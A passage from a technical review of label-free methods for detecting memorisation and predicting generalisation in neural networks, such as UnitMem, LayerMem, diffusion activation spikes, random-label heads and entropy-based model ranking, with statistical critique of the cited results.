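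Ballester and colleagues extended the method to larger networks by sampling 3,000 neurons at a time, favouring those that most often had the highest activation. They tested it on 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. For each dataset, they fitted the formula on half of the networks and predicted the gap for the other half. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average gap.

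The best R² was 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on SVHN. These results came from different summaries of the loops and clusters, and an evaluator would have to choose one summary in advance. The summary that did best on SVHN scored only 0.37 on CIFAR-10. A rival method based on how robust networks are to altered images reached 0.97 and 0.89.

Depth probably accounts for part of the success. The summaries separated the networks by their number of convolutional layers or blocks, and the gap depended strongly on depth. Ballester and colleagues also report a consistent pattern among networks of the same depth, but give no separate R² for it.

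The direction of the effect is also unclear. Among networks of the same depth, Ballester and colleagues found smaller gaps when clusters merged and loops filled in at larger distances, which they attribute to less correlated neurons learning more varied features. In Corneanu and colleagues' experiments, networks with small gaps had loops centred on smaller distances, which suggests more correlated neurons. Low correlation could plausibly indicate good generalisation in one set of networks and memorisation in another, as high entropy does in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. To fit the formula, an evaluator would therefore need networks with known test accuracy on a similar task, even though building the graph requires no labels.

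### What each measure requires

Several of these measures could rank a model that relies on a shortcut above one that learned the intended rule. Bansal and colleagues found that shortcuts make neurons less diverse, which should make a layer easier to compress and more tolerant of random ablation. Both were signs of good generalisation in the experiments above. Networks that had all learned the same shortcut might also look similar to one another, which could be mistaken for a sign of good generalisation.

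The table lists what an evaluator needs to calculate each measure as the researchers did. It also includes entropy and MI for comparison.

| Measure | Labels for the examples | Accuracy | Other trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factorisation | Yes, to sort by class and score answers | Yes | No |
| Random ablation | Yes, to score answers | Yes | No |
| Canonical correlation | No | No | Several for each set of training settings |
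| Intrinsic dimension | Only if calculated class by class | No | No |
| Length of the spanning tree | Yes, to sort by class | No | No |
| Topology of the correlation graph | No | Training accuracy, to estimate test accuracy | Many with known test accuracy |
| Mean entropy and mean MI | No | No | No, but a score means little without comparable networks |

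## Label-free tests for single neurons and single examples

Mean entropy and the other measures described so far give one score for a layer or a whole network. A bad score may suggest that the network has memorised something, but it doesn't show which examples the network stored or where. Some newer methods score individual neurons or examples, also without the correct labels.

### UnitMem: one unit and one training image

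In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) look for memorisation in image encoders trained without labels, an approach called self-supervised learning. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. One common training method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for different images.

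UnitMem scores a unit, meaning a neuron or a channel, in three steps:

1. For each training image x, make ten altered copies and average the unit's activation over them. Call the result μ(x).
2. Find the highest μ(x) for any image, μ_max.
3. Average μ(x) over all the other images to get μ_rest.

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If activations are never negative, the score is 0 when every image activates the unit equally and 1 when only one image activates it. A unit with an activation of 5 for one image and 0.5 for all the others scores (5 − 0.5) / (5 + 0.5), or 0.82.

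UnitMem's formula comes from class selectivity, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used in their work on single directions. Class selectivity compares a unit's highest mean activation for any class of test images with the average of its means for the other classes, so it needs labels. UnitMem compares single images instead of classes, uses training images instead of test images, and averages over altered copies of each image. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the altered copies lowered the scores.

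Units with high scores occur throughout the encoders. In one small encoder with eight convolutional layers, average UnitMem rose only from 0.37 in the first layer to 0.41 in the last, and every layer had at least one unit above 0.8.

UnitMem's formula does not include a comparison with a network that never saw the image, and an unusual photograph might activate a unit strongly even if it was not in the training set. The best evidence that UnitMem detects memorisation comes from SSLMem, an earlier measure that does include this comparison. Wang and colleagues took the tenth of last-layer units with the highest UnitMem and found the image that activated each unit most. There were only 15 such images for the 26 units, and their average SSLMem scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. Randomly chosen training images averaged about 0.31 on a similar score at the end of the same type of encoder.

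They also switched off a tenth of the encoder's units and trained a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4 per cent to 49.2 when they removed the units with the highest UnitMem, to 56.8 when they removed random units and to 62.6 when they removed the lowest-scoring units. High-scoring units matter to the encoder, but this doesn't show that they store particular images.

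Networks trained with labels seem to behave differently. Wang and colleagues report that in the later layers of such a network, most units are more selective for a class than for a single image. Their measure, ClassMem, is class selectivity calculated on training images.

This comparison is hard to interpret, because the highest activation for a single image can't be lower than the highest class average. With 100 classes of 100 images each, as in this experiment, ClassMem could exceed UnitMem by at most about 0.02 if both used the same non-negative activations. Any larger gap must come from a difference in the calculation, perhaps the altered copies, which only the UnitMem formula includes.

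### Private training and the need for training images

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. It caps each example's contribution to every weight update and adds random noise. The parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter.

Wang and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with no limit, ε = 20 and ε = 8. Average UnitMem fell as the limit became stricter, but some units still had high scores. One possible reason is that even ε = 8 is a loose limit. Roughly speaking, it allows a single image to change the probability of a given training outcome by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Another possible reason is that some units respond strongly to unusual images in general, which would raise UnitMem without any memorisation.

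An evaluator who has only fresh in-distribution images can't use UnitMem as intended. If a unit responds to one memorised image, its activation spikes only when that image is in the sample. In a fresh sample, the highest activation comes from a different image, so the score measures how selective the unit is in general.

Fresh images from the training distribution could serve as a control. Without memorisation, UnitMem should be about the same for them as for an equally large sample of training images.

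### LayerMem: comparing two encoders

LayerMem needs the training images and also a second encoder. Encoder f trains on the full dataset, while encoder g trains without 5,000 of the images. For one of those images, x, let D_f(x) be the average distance between a layer's outputs for two altered copies of x in encoder f, and let D_g(x) be the same distance in encoder g. The layer's score is the average, over the images tested, of

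[D_g(x) − D_f(x)] / [D_g(x) + D_f(x)]

If encoder f has memorised an image, its outputs for the two copies should be closer together than encoder g's, which makes the score positive. LayerMem resembles Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out score but uses distances instead of predictions, so it needs no labels.

| Images | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training images | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.308 |
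| 50 most memorised | 0.144 | 0.402 | 0.817 |
| 50 least memorised | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.073 |

The scores rise with depth partly because each layer receives the output of the layers before it, so Wang and colleagues also subtract the previous layer's score. On random training images, each layer from the second to the eighth added between 0.027 and 0.034 to the score of the layer before it, and the sixth added the most. Memorisation therefore seems to build up steadily across these layers.

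In a vision transformer's last block, the fully connected part added roughly twice as much as the attention part, which combines information from different areas of the image.

### Spiky activations in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Sometimes the result is nearly a copy of a training image. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting such copies from the model's activations.

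Their theory concerns a small network that removes noise from images using one hidden layer. If an image x is a list of d numbers, the hidden activations are

h(x) = max(Wᵀx, 0)

Each column of W holds one neuron's weights. The neuron's activation is high when the image resembles that column and zero when the two point in opposite directions.

Suppose the network has at least as many neurons as training images, and every pair of images points in partly opposite directions, so that xᵢᵀxⱼ is negative. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss then has a local minimum at which the columns are scaled copies of the images:

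W = (r₁x₁, …, rₙxₙ, 0, …, 0)

For a slightly noisy version of stored image i, neuron i has a large activation of about rᵢxᵢᵀxᵢ. Any other neuron j has a pre-activation of about rⱼxⱼᵀxᵢ, which is negative, so its activation is zero, leaving a single spike at neuron i.

When there are far more images than neurons, the network can't have a separate neuron for each image. If the images form well-separated clusters, there is a local minimum at which each cluster has its own group of neurons, which represents the main ways the cluster varies. Each image then activates several neurons in its cluster's group. Zhang and colleagues call this a balanced representation.

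The condition for memorisation is strict, since at most d + 1 images can all point away from one another in d dimensions. But in experiments with overlapping images, small networks still learned a processed version of the stored images.

### From spikes to a variance score

To measure how spiky an image's activations are, Zhang and colleagues take their standard deviation across one layer. Suppose k of the layer's p neurons are equally active, the rest are at zero, and the squares of all the activations add up to E. Each active neuron then has an activation of √(E/k), and the mean over the layer is √(kE)/p. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

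variance = E/p − kE/p² = (E/p)(1 − k/p)

The variance is highest when only one neuron is active and zero when all are equally active. The table gives the standard deviation for p = 100 and E = 100. It also gives the ℓ4/ℓ2 ratio, another measure that Zhang and colleagues tried. This ratio is the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers, divided by the square root of the sum of squares.

| Active neurons | Standard deviation | ℓ4/ℓ2 ratio |
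|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.32 |

Spreading the activation over ten neurons instead of one lowers the standard deviation by only about 5 per cent, while doubling every activation doubles it. The score may therefore work partly because memorised images produce larger activations overall. But Zhang and colleagues report that the ℓ4/ℓ2 ratio, which doesn't depend on the activations' overall size, separates memorised from new images about as well. How concentrated the activation is in a few neurons therefore seems to matter too.

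### Detection rates

To test a generated image, Zhang and colleagues add a little noise to it, run it through the model without a text prompt and record one layer's activations. They keep the highest activation of each channel and flag the image if the standard deviation of these values is above a threshold.

In the results below, AUC is the probability that a random memorised image scores higher than a random new one. The detection rate is the share of memorised images flagged at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of new ones.

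| Model and training data | AUC | Detection rate | Best rival's AUC | Best rival's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LAION | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.986 | 96.1% |
| DiT, ImageNet | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971 | 52.8% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713 | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, the new method performs about as well as one that compares the model's output with and without the prompt, and has the advantage of not needing the prompt. A method based on the model's attention to the prompt detected 50 per cent of memorised images, and one that checks whether a prompt keeps producing the same image detected 2 per cent.

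The only other method that works without a prompt examines how the model's output changes around the image. It detected 91.5 per cent on Stable Diffusion and was the only competing method tested on the other two models.

On Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues' method took 0.067 seconds and the attention method took 0.009, so their claim that their method is also the most efficient isn't quite right there.

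For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the test was easier than real use would be. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and left out the images in between. An evaluator would also need some images known to be new to set the threshold.

The method tests images that the model generated, but one result suggests a use for fresh in-distribution images. A small network that had memorised its training images produced spiky activations for unseen images too, because these activated only the neurons whose stored images they resembled. The score therefore doesn't separate stored images from unseen ones in such a network. It might still help to compare whole networks, because a network that generalised gave balanced activations for both training and unseen images. The evidence comes from small networks trained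 on 5 or 10,000 pictures of faces, and the standard deviation would also vary with the overall size of each network's activations.

### Predicting random labels

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give each training image a fixed random label in addition to its real one. An extra output layer, called a head, learns to predict the random label from the activations of a chosen layer. Only the head learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network trains as usual.

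The head can predict a random label reliably only if the activations distinguish that particular image from others, including others of the same class.

Becker and colleagues treat the head's accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of possible networks H can fit random labels. For m images with random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

E[max over h in H of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

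If every network outputs +1 or −1, the value is 1 when, for every possible labelling, some network in the set fits it. By a standard theorem, error on new data is, with high probability, at most the training error plus this complexity plus a term that shrinks as m grows. The theorem requires a set of networks fixed in advance, but here the head uses features that the main network learned from the same images. The head's accuracy is therefore a rough substitute and provides no guarantee.

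In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels from the last layer by the end of training, and almost none from the first layer. There were 100,000 possible labels.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such a head, which has about 77 million weights with 768 neurons as input, could memorise the labels by itself. They froze the network at different stages and trained a new head each time. The head failed on a network with random weights, which shows that it needed a trained main network.

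Training might also produce features that distinguish images the network has never seen. Fitting a new head to random labels on the same number of unseen images would show how much of the 70 per cent depends on memorisation. The size of the head and the number of possible labels also affect the percentage, so a fair comparison between networks must keep both the same.

### When less memorisation helps

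Becker and colleagues also added a penalty that discourages the main network from producing activations that let the head predict an image's random label. They print it as log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the head gives to that label. The sign seems to be wrong, because minimising this expression would reward memorisation. The penalty they describe is −log(1 − p).

The effect of the penalty on generalisation varied:

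- **ImageNet:** test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent, while training accuracy fell.
- **CIFAR-100:** test accuracy fell, while training accuracy stayed the same.
- **Parts of ImageNet:** test accuracy improved only when the network trained on a large share of the images.
- **ImageNet with some wrong labels:** test accuracy improved substantially.
- **Yahoo! Answers, a text dataset:** test accuracy did not improve for the language model RoBERTa.

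Reshuffling the random labels in every epoch, so that the head had nothing to learn, eliminated the improvement on ImageNet. The improvement therefore probably came from reducing memorisation.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when there are too few examples to show what a class has in common. In a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Part of the drop on CIFAR-100 occurs because some of its test images are near-copies of training images. Replacing them made the penalty less harmful.

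The penalty can also move memorisation elsewhere. When Becker and colleagues applied it only to the last of twelve layers, heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. Measuring a single layer could therefore underestimate how much a network has memorised.

For individual images, the head's accuracy has almost no correlation with Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out memorisation score (0.08 on CIFAR-100, averaged over 50 training runs). Repeated estimates for the same image had a correlation of about 0.9, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Becker and colleagues explain that the leave-one-out score is low for any image the network could have classified without training on it, even if the network also stored it.

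### How spikes can go with high entropy

The head's accuracy should rise with neuron diversity, since Bansal and colleagues found high entropy and low MI in networks that stored shuffled labels.

A spike and high entropy can describe different parts of the same data, so they are not necessarily opposites. The diffusion score describes one example's activations across neurons, while entropy describes one neuron's activations across examples.

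Suppose a layer with four neurons runs on four images. Each image produces the same four activation values, arranged so that each neuron takes each value once.

| Activations for each image | Standard deviation across neurons | UnitMem of each neuron | Entropy of each neuron, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 5.20 | 1.00 | 0.81 bits |
| 9, 2, 1, 0 | 3.54 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.29 | 2 bits |

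In the second row of the table, every image produces a spike, but each neuron still has the highest entropy possible for four images because its smaller activations also differ. The balanced activations in the last row have the same entropy.

Neurons with spikes can also have very low entropy. If each of 1,000 images activated only its own neuron, every neuron would have a UnitMem of 1 but an entropy of about 0.01 bits, and the MI between neurons would be almost zero. The low MI would match Bansal and colleagues' results for memorised examples, but the low entropy would not.

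The conflict may disappear on held-out images, which Bansal and colleagues used. If a neuron stores one training image, its activation for a new image depends on how similar the two images are. That similarity varies, so the neuron's entropy could be high. Adding the stored image to the sample would then lower the entropy, because its extreme activation would widen the bins.

Zhang and colleagues mention that entropy across a single image's activations also works for detecting memorised images. If they calculate it from each neuron's share of the total activation, a memorised image has low entropy.

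## Ranking trained models by entropy and mutual information

To choose between trained models, Bansal and colleagues give each model a single score, either the mean entropy of its neurons or the mean mutual information between pairs of its neurons, and rank the models by it. They also rank the models by a score that requires labels, and use Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agree.

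The labelled score is validation accuracy for the coloured digits, the reviews with adjectives and the two datasets with shuffled labels. For the biographies, it is one of three measures of gender bias. Bansal and colleagues give no tau for the animal photographs, which have only two training sets, so tau could only be 1 or −1.

They trained 25 or 50 networks on each of the first four datasets but seem to have ranked only five models. Every tau they report for these datasets is a multiple of 0.2, as it must be when ranking five models without ties. They probably averaged the networks trained at each alpha or beta. Averaging removes much of the variation between training runs, which makes the averages easier to rank than single networks. They also don't specify which layers they averaged over, although on the adjective reviews only the later layers differed clearly.

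### Results for entropy, MI and weight norms

The table compares entropy and MI with the three weight norms that Bansal and colleagues used as baselines. They left out the path norm for the language models because there is no established way to calculate it for transformers.

| Dataset | Labelled score | Mean entropy | Mean MI | 2-norm | Frobenius norm | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Adjectives | Validation accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.40 | – |
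| Colored MNIST | Validation accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled IMDb | Validation accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| Shuffled MNIST | Validation accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bias-in-Bios | Compression | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.20 | – |
| Bias-in-Bios | TPR gap | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.07 | – |
| Bias-in-Bios | Sufficiency gap | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.07 | – |

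Entropy and MI do best on the two synthetic shortcuts. The 2-norm is almost unrelated to accuracy there, and the Frobenius norm works on the digits but not on the reviews. These rankings probably come from activations on data where the shortcut no longer held, so they don't show that the method works on in-distribution data.

For models trained on shuffled labels, a norm of the weights can rank them as well as entropy or MI does, or better. The 2-norm ordered the IMDb models perfectly, while entropy got two pairs wrong and MI got one wrong. But the results depend heavily on which norm is used. The Frobenius norm ranked the digit models perfectly but put the IMDb models in exactly the reverse order, so using it to choose among them would have selected the worst one.

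Bansal and colleagues describe the correlations as high for all the comparisons, but that doesn't fit the biographies, where a tau of 0.07 means that MI ordered eight pairs of models correctly and seven incorrectly. The 2-norm did much better on both gaps. This may be because subsampling discards biographies and so shortens training, which leaves the weights closer to their pre-trained values. The 2-norm might then reflect how long a model trained rather than how biased it is.

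### Three ways to rank the biography models

The low values on the biographies are partly due to the labelled scores, which don't agree with each other. Compression measures how easily a probe can extract gender from the activations. The true positive rate (TPR) gap measures how much more often the model correctly identifies the occupations of one gender than of the other. The sufficiency gap takes everyone the model classifies as, for example, a teacher, and compares the true occupations of the women with those of the whole group.

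The models come from *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022), which gives averages over ten seeds for four training sets. All four models had an accuracy between 85.1 and 86.1 per cent, so accuracy did not help in choosing between them. Lower numbers in the table mean less bias, and the TPR gaps are sums over all occupations.

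| Training set | Compression | TPR gap | Sufficiency gap | TPR gap after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39 | 9.45 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 8.32 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 4.93 | 1.99 |

The scrubbed model is the least biased as measured by compression, but the subsampled model is the least biased by both gaps. The oversampled model has twice the compression of the original but slightly smaller gaps. Across these four models, the tau between compression and either gap is only 0.33. Bansal and colleagues report a tau of 0.47 for their own models, so a ranking that matched one of these scores perfectly would still have been a mediocre match for another.

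The last column may explain why. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final classification layer, much of the subsampled model's bias returned, and ranking the four models by TPR gap then gave the same order as ranking them by compression. They call this kind of debiasing superficial because the network still encodes gender and only the final layer has stopped using it.

Bansal and colleagues calculate entropy and MI from the layers before the classification layer. Their measures therefore can't detect a change in how that last layer uses gender, so compression is the fairer test of them. But an evaluator who plans to use the model as it is needs to know about its answers, and has more reason to care about compression if they plan to retrain the last layer for another task.

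Chance also affects the labelled ranking. Over ten seeds, compression was 4.12 (standard deviation 1.24) for the original model and 3.57 (standard deviation 1.52) for the subsampled model. This difference was not statistically significant, and Bansal and colleagues used only five of those seeds.

Their paper is inconsistent about the number of biography models. Its table of computing time lists five, but there were probably six. The taus are all multiples of 1/15 (0.47 is 7/15 and 0.87 is 13/15), and six models form fifteen pairs. Five models can't give a tau of 0.47 without ties, and the likely ties don't give it either. Six also fits the description of the training sets, which were original, subsampled or oversampled, each with raw or scrubbed text.

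### How much five or six models can show

The p-value in the next table is the probability that a random ranking would give a tau at least as far from zero, in either direction. The last column gives the worst model that could be ranked first at that tau. For example, if three pairs among six models are in the wrong order, the fourth-best model can be ranked first.

| Models | Tau | Wrong pairs | Two-sided p-value | Worst possible choice |
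|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.017 | The best |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.083 | Second best |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.23 | Third best |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.017 | Second best |
| 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.14 | Fourth best |
| 6 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.27 | Fifth best |
| 6 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.47 | The worst |
| 6 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.72 | The worst |
| 6 | 0.07 | 7 | 1.00 | The worst |

In a two-sided test at the usual threshold of 0.05, the results for entropy and MI are significant only where they rank the digit networks perfectly. That test is a little strict, because Bansal and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect. A one-sided test halves the p-values, to 0.042 for rank correlations of 0.80 and to 0.12 for a correlation of 0.60 with five models. No result on the biographies is significant for either measure, even with a one-sided test.

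The 2-norm's tau of 0.87 on the sufficiency gap does reach it, but this is the highest of twelve taus for the biographies, so it could well be luck.

Together, the four synthetic experiments show much more convincingly than any one of them alone that mean entropy and mean MI follow alpha and beta. MI put a total of two pairs of models in the wrong order across the four datasets, and the probability that four random rankings would do at least as well is less than one in a million. Entropy got three pairs wrong, for which the probability is about four in a million.

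Alpha and beta varied in steps of 0.25, which is too coarse to show whether the measures can order models that differ by less. It is also unclear whether MI is better than entropy, because the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 on Shuffled IMDb comes from a single pair of models.

Ranking more models would make smaller values of tau significant. With ten models, a tau of 0.51 is significant at the 0.05 level, and with twenty, about 0.33 is enough. Bansal and colleagues had already trained enough networks on the digits and the reviews to run such a test. They could have ranked the networks individually, both across settings and within each one, and reported how much tau varied from seed to seed.

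### Choosing the direction

The most accurate networks had the highest entropy on Colored MNIST but the lowest on Shuffled MNIST. Entropy can therefore have a tau of 1.00 on both datasets only if higher entropy is ranked as better on the first and worse on the second. If higher entropy were ranked as better on both, the taus would be 1.00 on Colored MNIST and −1.00 on Shuffled MNIST.

This weakens one of the arguments for entropy and MI over norms. Bansal and colleagues point out that their measures have a positive tau in every experiment, while the norms are inconsistent. But the positive signs depend on knowing which kind of memorisation each experiment induced, and Bansal and colleagues don't specify a direction for the norms. If a smaller norm is counted as better throughout, the Frobenius and path norms rank both sets of digit networks with a tau of at least 0.80. Entropy can't do this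 with a single rule.

Using entropy and MI together doesn't solve the problem, because both measures place networks on the same scale, with those that rely on shortcuts at one end and those that store examples at the other. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a user must either know which kind of memorisation to expect or have one model that generalises well.

Knowledge of the data may be enough to decide whether to prefer higher or lower entropy. If experts checked the labels carefully but all the photographs came from two hospitals, shortcuts are the main worry and higher entropy is better. If anonymous volunteers supplied the labels, stored noise may be the bigger risk. A small labelled in-distribution sample also helps, since high accuracy on it makes harmful label noise unlikely, but the method then requires labels.

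A model that generalises well can serve as a reference point. Suppose its mean entropy is 2.5 nats and three candidates have 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0. The candidate at 2.4 is closest and looks safest. Choosing between the other two is harder, because 0.4 nats below the reference and 0.5 nats above it are signs of different failures, and nobody has measured how much each failure reduces accuracy.

The method also needs a reference model that is known to generalise. Establishing this usually takes the labelled OOD data that the method is meant to replace, and someone who has such a model may not need another. The method probably suits routine retraining best. A team that tested one version thoroughly could compare later versions with it, provided that the architecture and the examples stay the same.

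Stored examples are not always harmful either, so knowing the direction isn't always enough. Bayat and colleagues trained three regression models on the same type of noisy data until each fitted its training points almost exactly. The models differed in how much random variation, unique to each example, their inputs contained:

- With a little of it, the model learned the true curve and stored the errors as sharp spikes at the training points. Its predictions elsewhere were good.
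- With ten times as much, it learned the true curve only partly and relied more on the random variation.
- With none, it had to bend the curve through every noisy point and generalised very badly.

All three models memorised their training data, but only one generalised well. Bayat and colleagues did not measure entropy, but if entropy rises whenever a network memorises examples, ranking by entropy could place a model that memorised harmlessly below one that memorised less but also learned less.

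### Networks that do both

A network can also use a shortcut and store examples at the same time. Bayat and colleagues argue that this combination makes shortcuts so damaging.

In their toy problem, each input has a core feature that indicates the correct label, a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90 per cent of training examples, and random noise unique to that example. The shortcut has a larger scale, so the network learns it first. What happens next depends on the noise:

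1. Without noise, the network has no way to fit the remaining 10 per cent except by learning the core feature. It does so and generalises.
2. With noise, the network can recognise each exception by its noise and store the label. The training error falls to zero, and nothing pushes the network to learn the core feature.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. As the number of training examples grows and the penalty on large weights shrinks at a suitable rate, the classifier gets every training example right but predicts new ones from the shortcut. The proof requires enough dimensions of noise for the examples to be nearly unrelated, and a shortcut strong enough for the classifier to learn it faster than anything else. If the shortcut holds 90 per cent of the time, the classifier is right on about 90 per cent of new in-distribution examples, but on only half once the shortcut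 stops working.

Bayat and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the Waterbirds pictures. They estimated a leave-one-out memorisation score for each training image, and the scores were higher for birds on the unusual background than on the usual one.

In such a network, the two effects on entropy and MI work against each other. Suppose four networks have 100 neurons each. A neuron that follows the shortcut has an entropy of 1 bit and the same activations as every other such neuron. A neuron that stores examples has an entropy of 5 bits and zero MI with any other neuron. In the network that generalises, every neuron has an entropy of 3 bits and every pair of neurons has an MI of 0.25 bits.

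| Network | Mean entropy | Mean MI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shortcut neurons | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50 shortcut neurons, 50 storing examples | 3 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 100 neurons of the network that generalises | 3 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 100 neurons storing examples | 5 bits | 0 bits |

Bayat and colleagues warn about networks like the mixed one, but its means are the same as those of the network that generalises. A reference model wouldn't help, because the mixed network would match it. A histogram would help, because the mixed network's entropies form two separate groups, although in real networks the groups would overlap much more than in this example. Bansal and colleagues plot the full distributions for their networks but use only the means for ranking.

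Complete cancellation is probably rare. You et al. found that a few channels had a large effect on the exceptions in Waterbirds, and if so few neurons store them, the shortcut should dominate the average. With 90 shortcut neurons and 10 storing examples, the means in the example would be 1.4 bits of entropy and 0.81 bits of MI, which still look like a shortcut. But that network would rank above one with 100 shortcut neurons, even though it differs only in storing examples. Partial cancellation could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

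Bansal and colleagues varied alpha and beta only in separate experiments. Training networks on coloured digits with every combination of alpha and beta values would show how strong the cancellation is. The original version of the coloured digits would be a good place to start because it already combines the colour shortcut with wrong labels.

### Different models trained on the same data

In each of these rankings, the models had the same architecture and nearly the same training settings but different training data. An evaluator who knew that one model's training data contained twice as many wrong labels as another's would have little need for entropy to choose between them. People who choose between models usually have one training set and have tried several architectures, learning rates or random seeds, or have saved checkpoints from one long run.

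Bansal and colleagues warn that scores may not be comparable across model families, architectures or training settings. They tested this only for depth, using entropy but not MI. Width, dropout and learning rate could also shift the mean scores without changing how well a network generalises. Ranking the candidates separately within each architecture avoids the problem but leaves no way to compare the best candidates from different architectures.

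Networks that differ only in their random seed also avoid this problem, and they can still generalise very differently. The 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained on identical data are an obvious test case. If mean MI, computed on ordinary unlabelled sentence pairs, could identify the models that generalise better, that would be far stronger evidence than any result so far.

The mean entropy of several hundred neurons can be quite stable, so the wide spread of entropies within each network is less of an obstacle to ranking than it looks. The ranking's reliability depends on how much the mean changes when someone trains the same network again, which Bansal and colleagues don't report.

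### Larger models and replications

The largest network in these experiments is RoBERTa-base, with 123 million weights, and Bansal and colleagues call for research on how the measures behave as models and datasets grow. As of October 2026, there seems to be no such study and no independent replication of the rankings. The code and data are public, and a replication would need little compute, since the original experiments took about 190 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

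The amount of computation needn't prevent a test on larger models either. A layer of 4,096 neurons, a common width in language models with several billion weights, has about 8.4 million pairs, 28 times as many as a layer of RoBERTa-base. But the ranking uses only the mean MI, which can be estimated from a sample of pairs. If the MI values have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, a random sample of 10,000 pairs gives the layer's mean to within about 0.006 nats, apart from errors in the individual estimates.

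The closest work on larger models, *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), uses other methods. They designed tasks on which a model either memorises or generalises, then looked for neurons that behave differently in the two cases. They found distinct sets of neurons for the two behaviours in a GPT-2 model trained from scratch and in a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2 model, and could push the models towards either behaviour by changing those neurons' activations. If memorisation and generalisation involve different neurons in large models generally, a mean over all neurons would mix the two sets.

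*Entropy-Lens* (2025) measures the entropy of a language model's predictions at each layer, rather than the entropy of single neurons. This entropy does not simply rise or fall with depth, and it varies with the model family, the task and the prompt format. Neuron entropy may behave differently, but it would be unwise to assume that a rule from small classifiers carries over to large language models.

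### When the ranking is usable

Given this evidence, entropy and MI are better suited to deciding which models to test first with labelled data than to making the final choice. Even for that, several conditions should hold:

- The candidates have the same architecture, size and training settings, and the evaluator measures them on the same examples, with the same number of bins and the same k.
- The evaluator knows whether shortcuts or stored noise are the greater risk, or has a comparable model that generalises well.
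- The candidates differ mainly in one kind of memorisation, and by a lot.
- If the risk is a shortcut, the unlabelled examples include some where it fails. MI in particular may not separate the models otherwise.
- The evaluator chooses the measure and the layers before seeing any labelled results. With five models and twelve unrelated measures to pick from, the chance that at least one reaches a tau of 0.80 by luck is about 40 per cent.

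## Other ways to choose a model from in-distribution data

Bansal and colleagues compared entropy and MI with weight norms on models trained on different data. Other researchers have tried to improve on validation accuracy for choosing between models or checkpoints trained on the same data, which is a harder and more common task. Three of the methods below use activations, and the fourth uses only the model's answers.

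### Neuron activation coverage

Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run, because untested code may hide bugs. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, apply this idea to neural networks. They count a neuron as covered if at least one training example activates it above a threshold, and train the network to cover as many neurons as possible. They reason that a neuron that stays inactive throughout training may cause an error when an unfamiliar input activates it.

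Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, replace this yes-or-no count with the distribution of each neuron's values, and use it to choose between checkpoints. They calculate the score in four steps:

1. For each training example, record the neuron's activation z and the gradient ∂D/∂z, which is how fast D changes as z changes. D measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from treating all classes as equally likely.
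2. Combine the two into the neuron's state, s = σ(α · z · ∂D/∂z). The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it does so.
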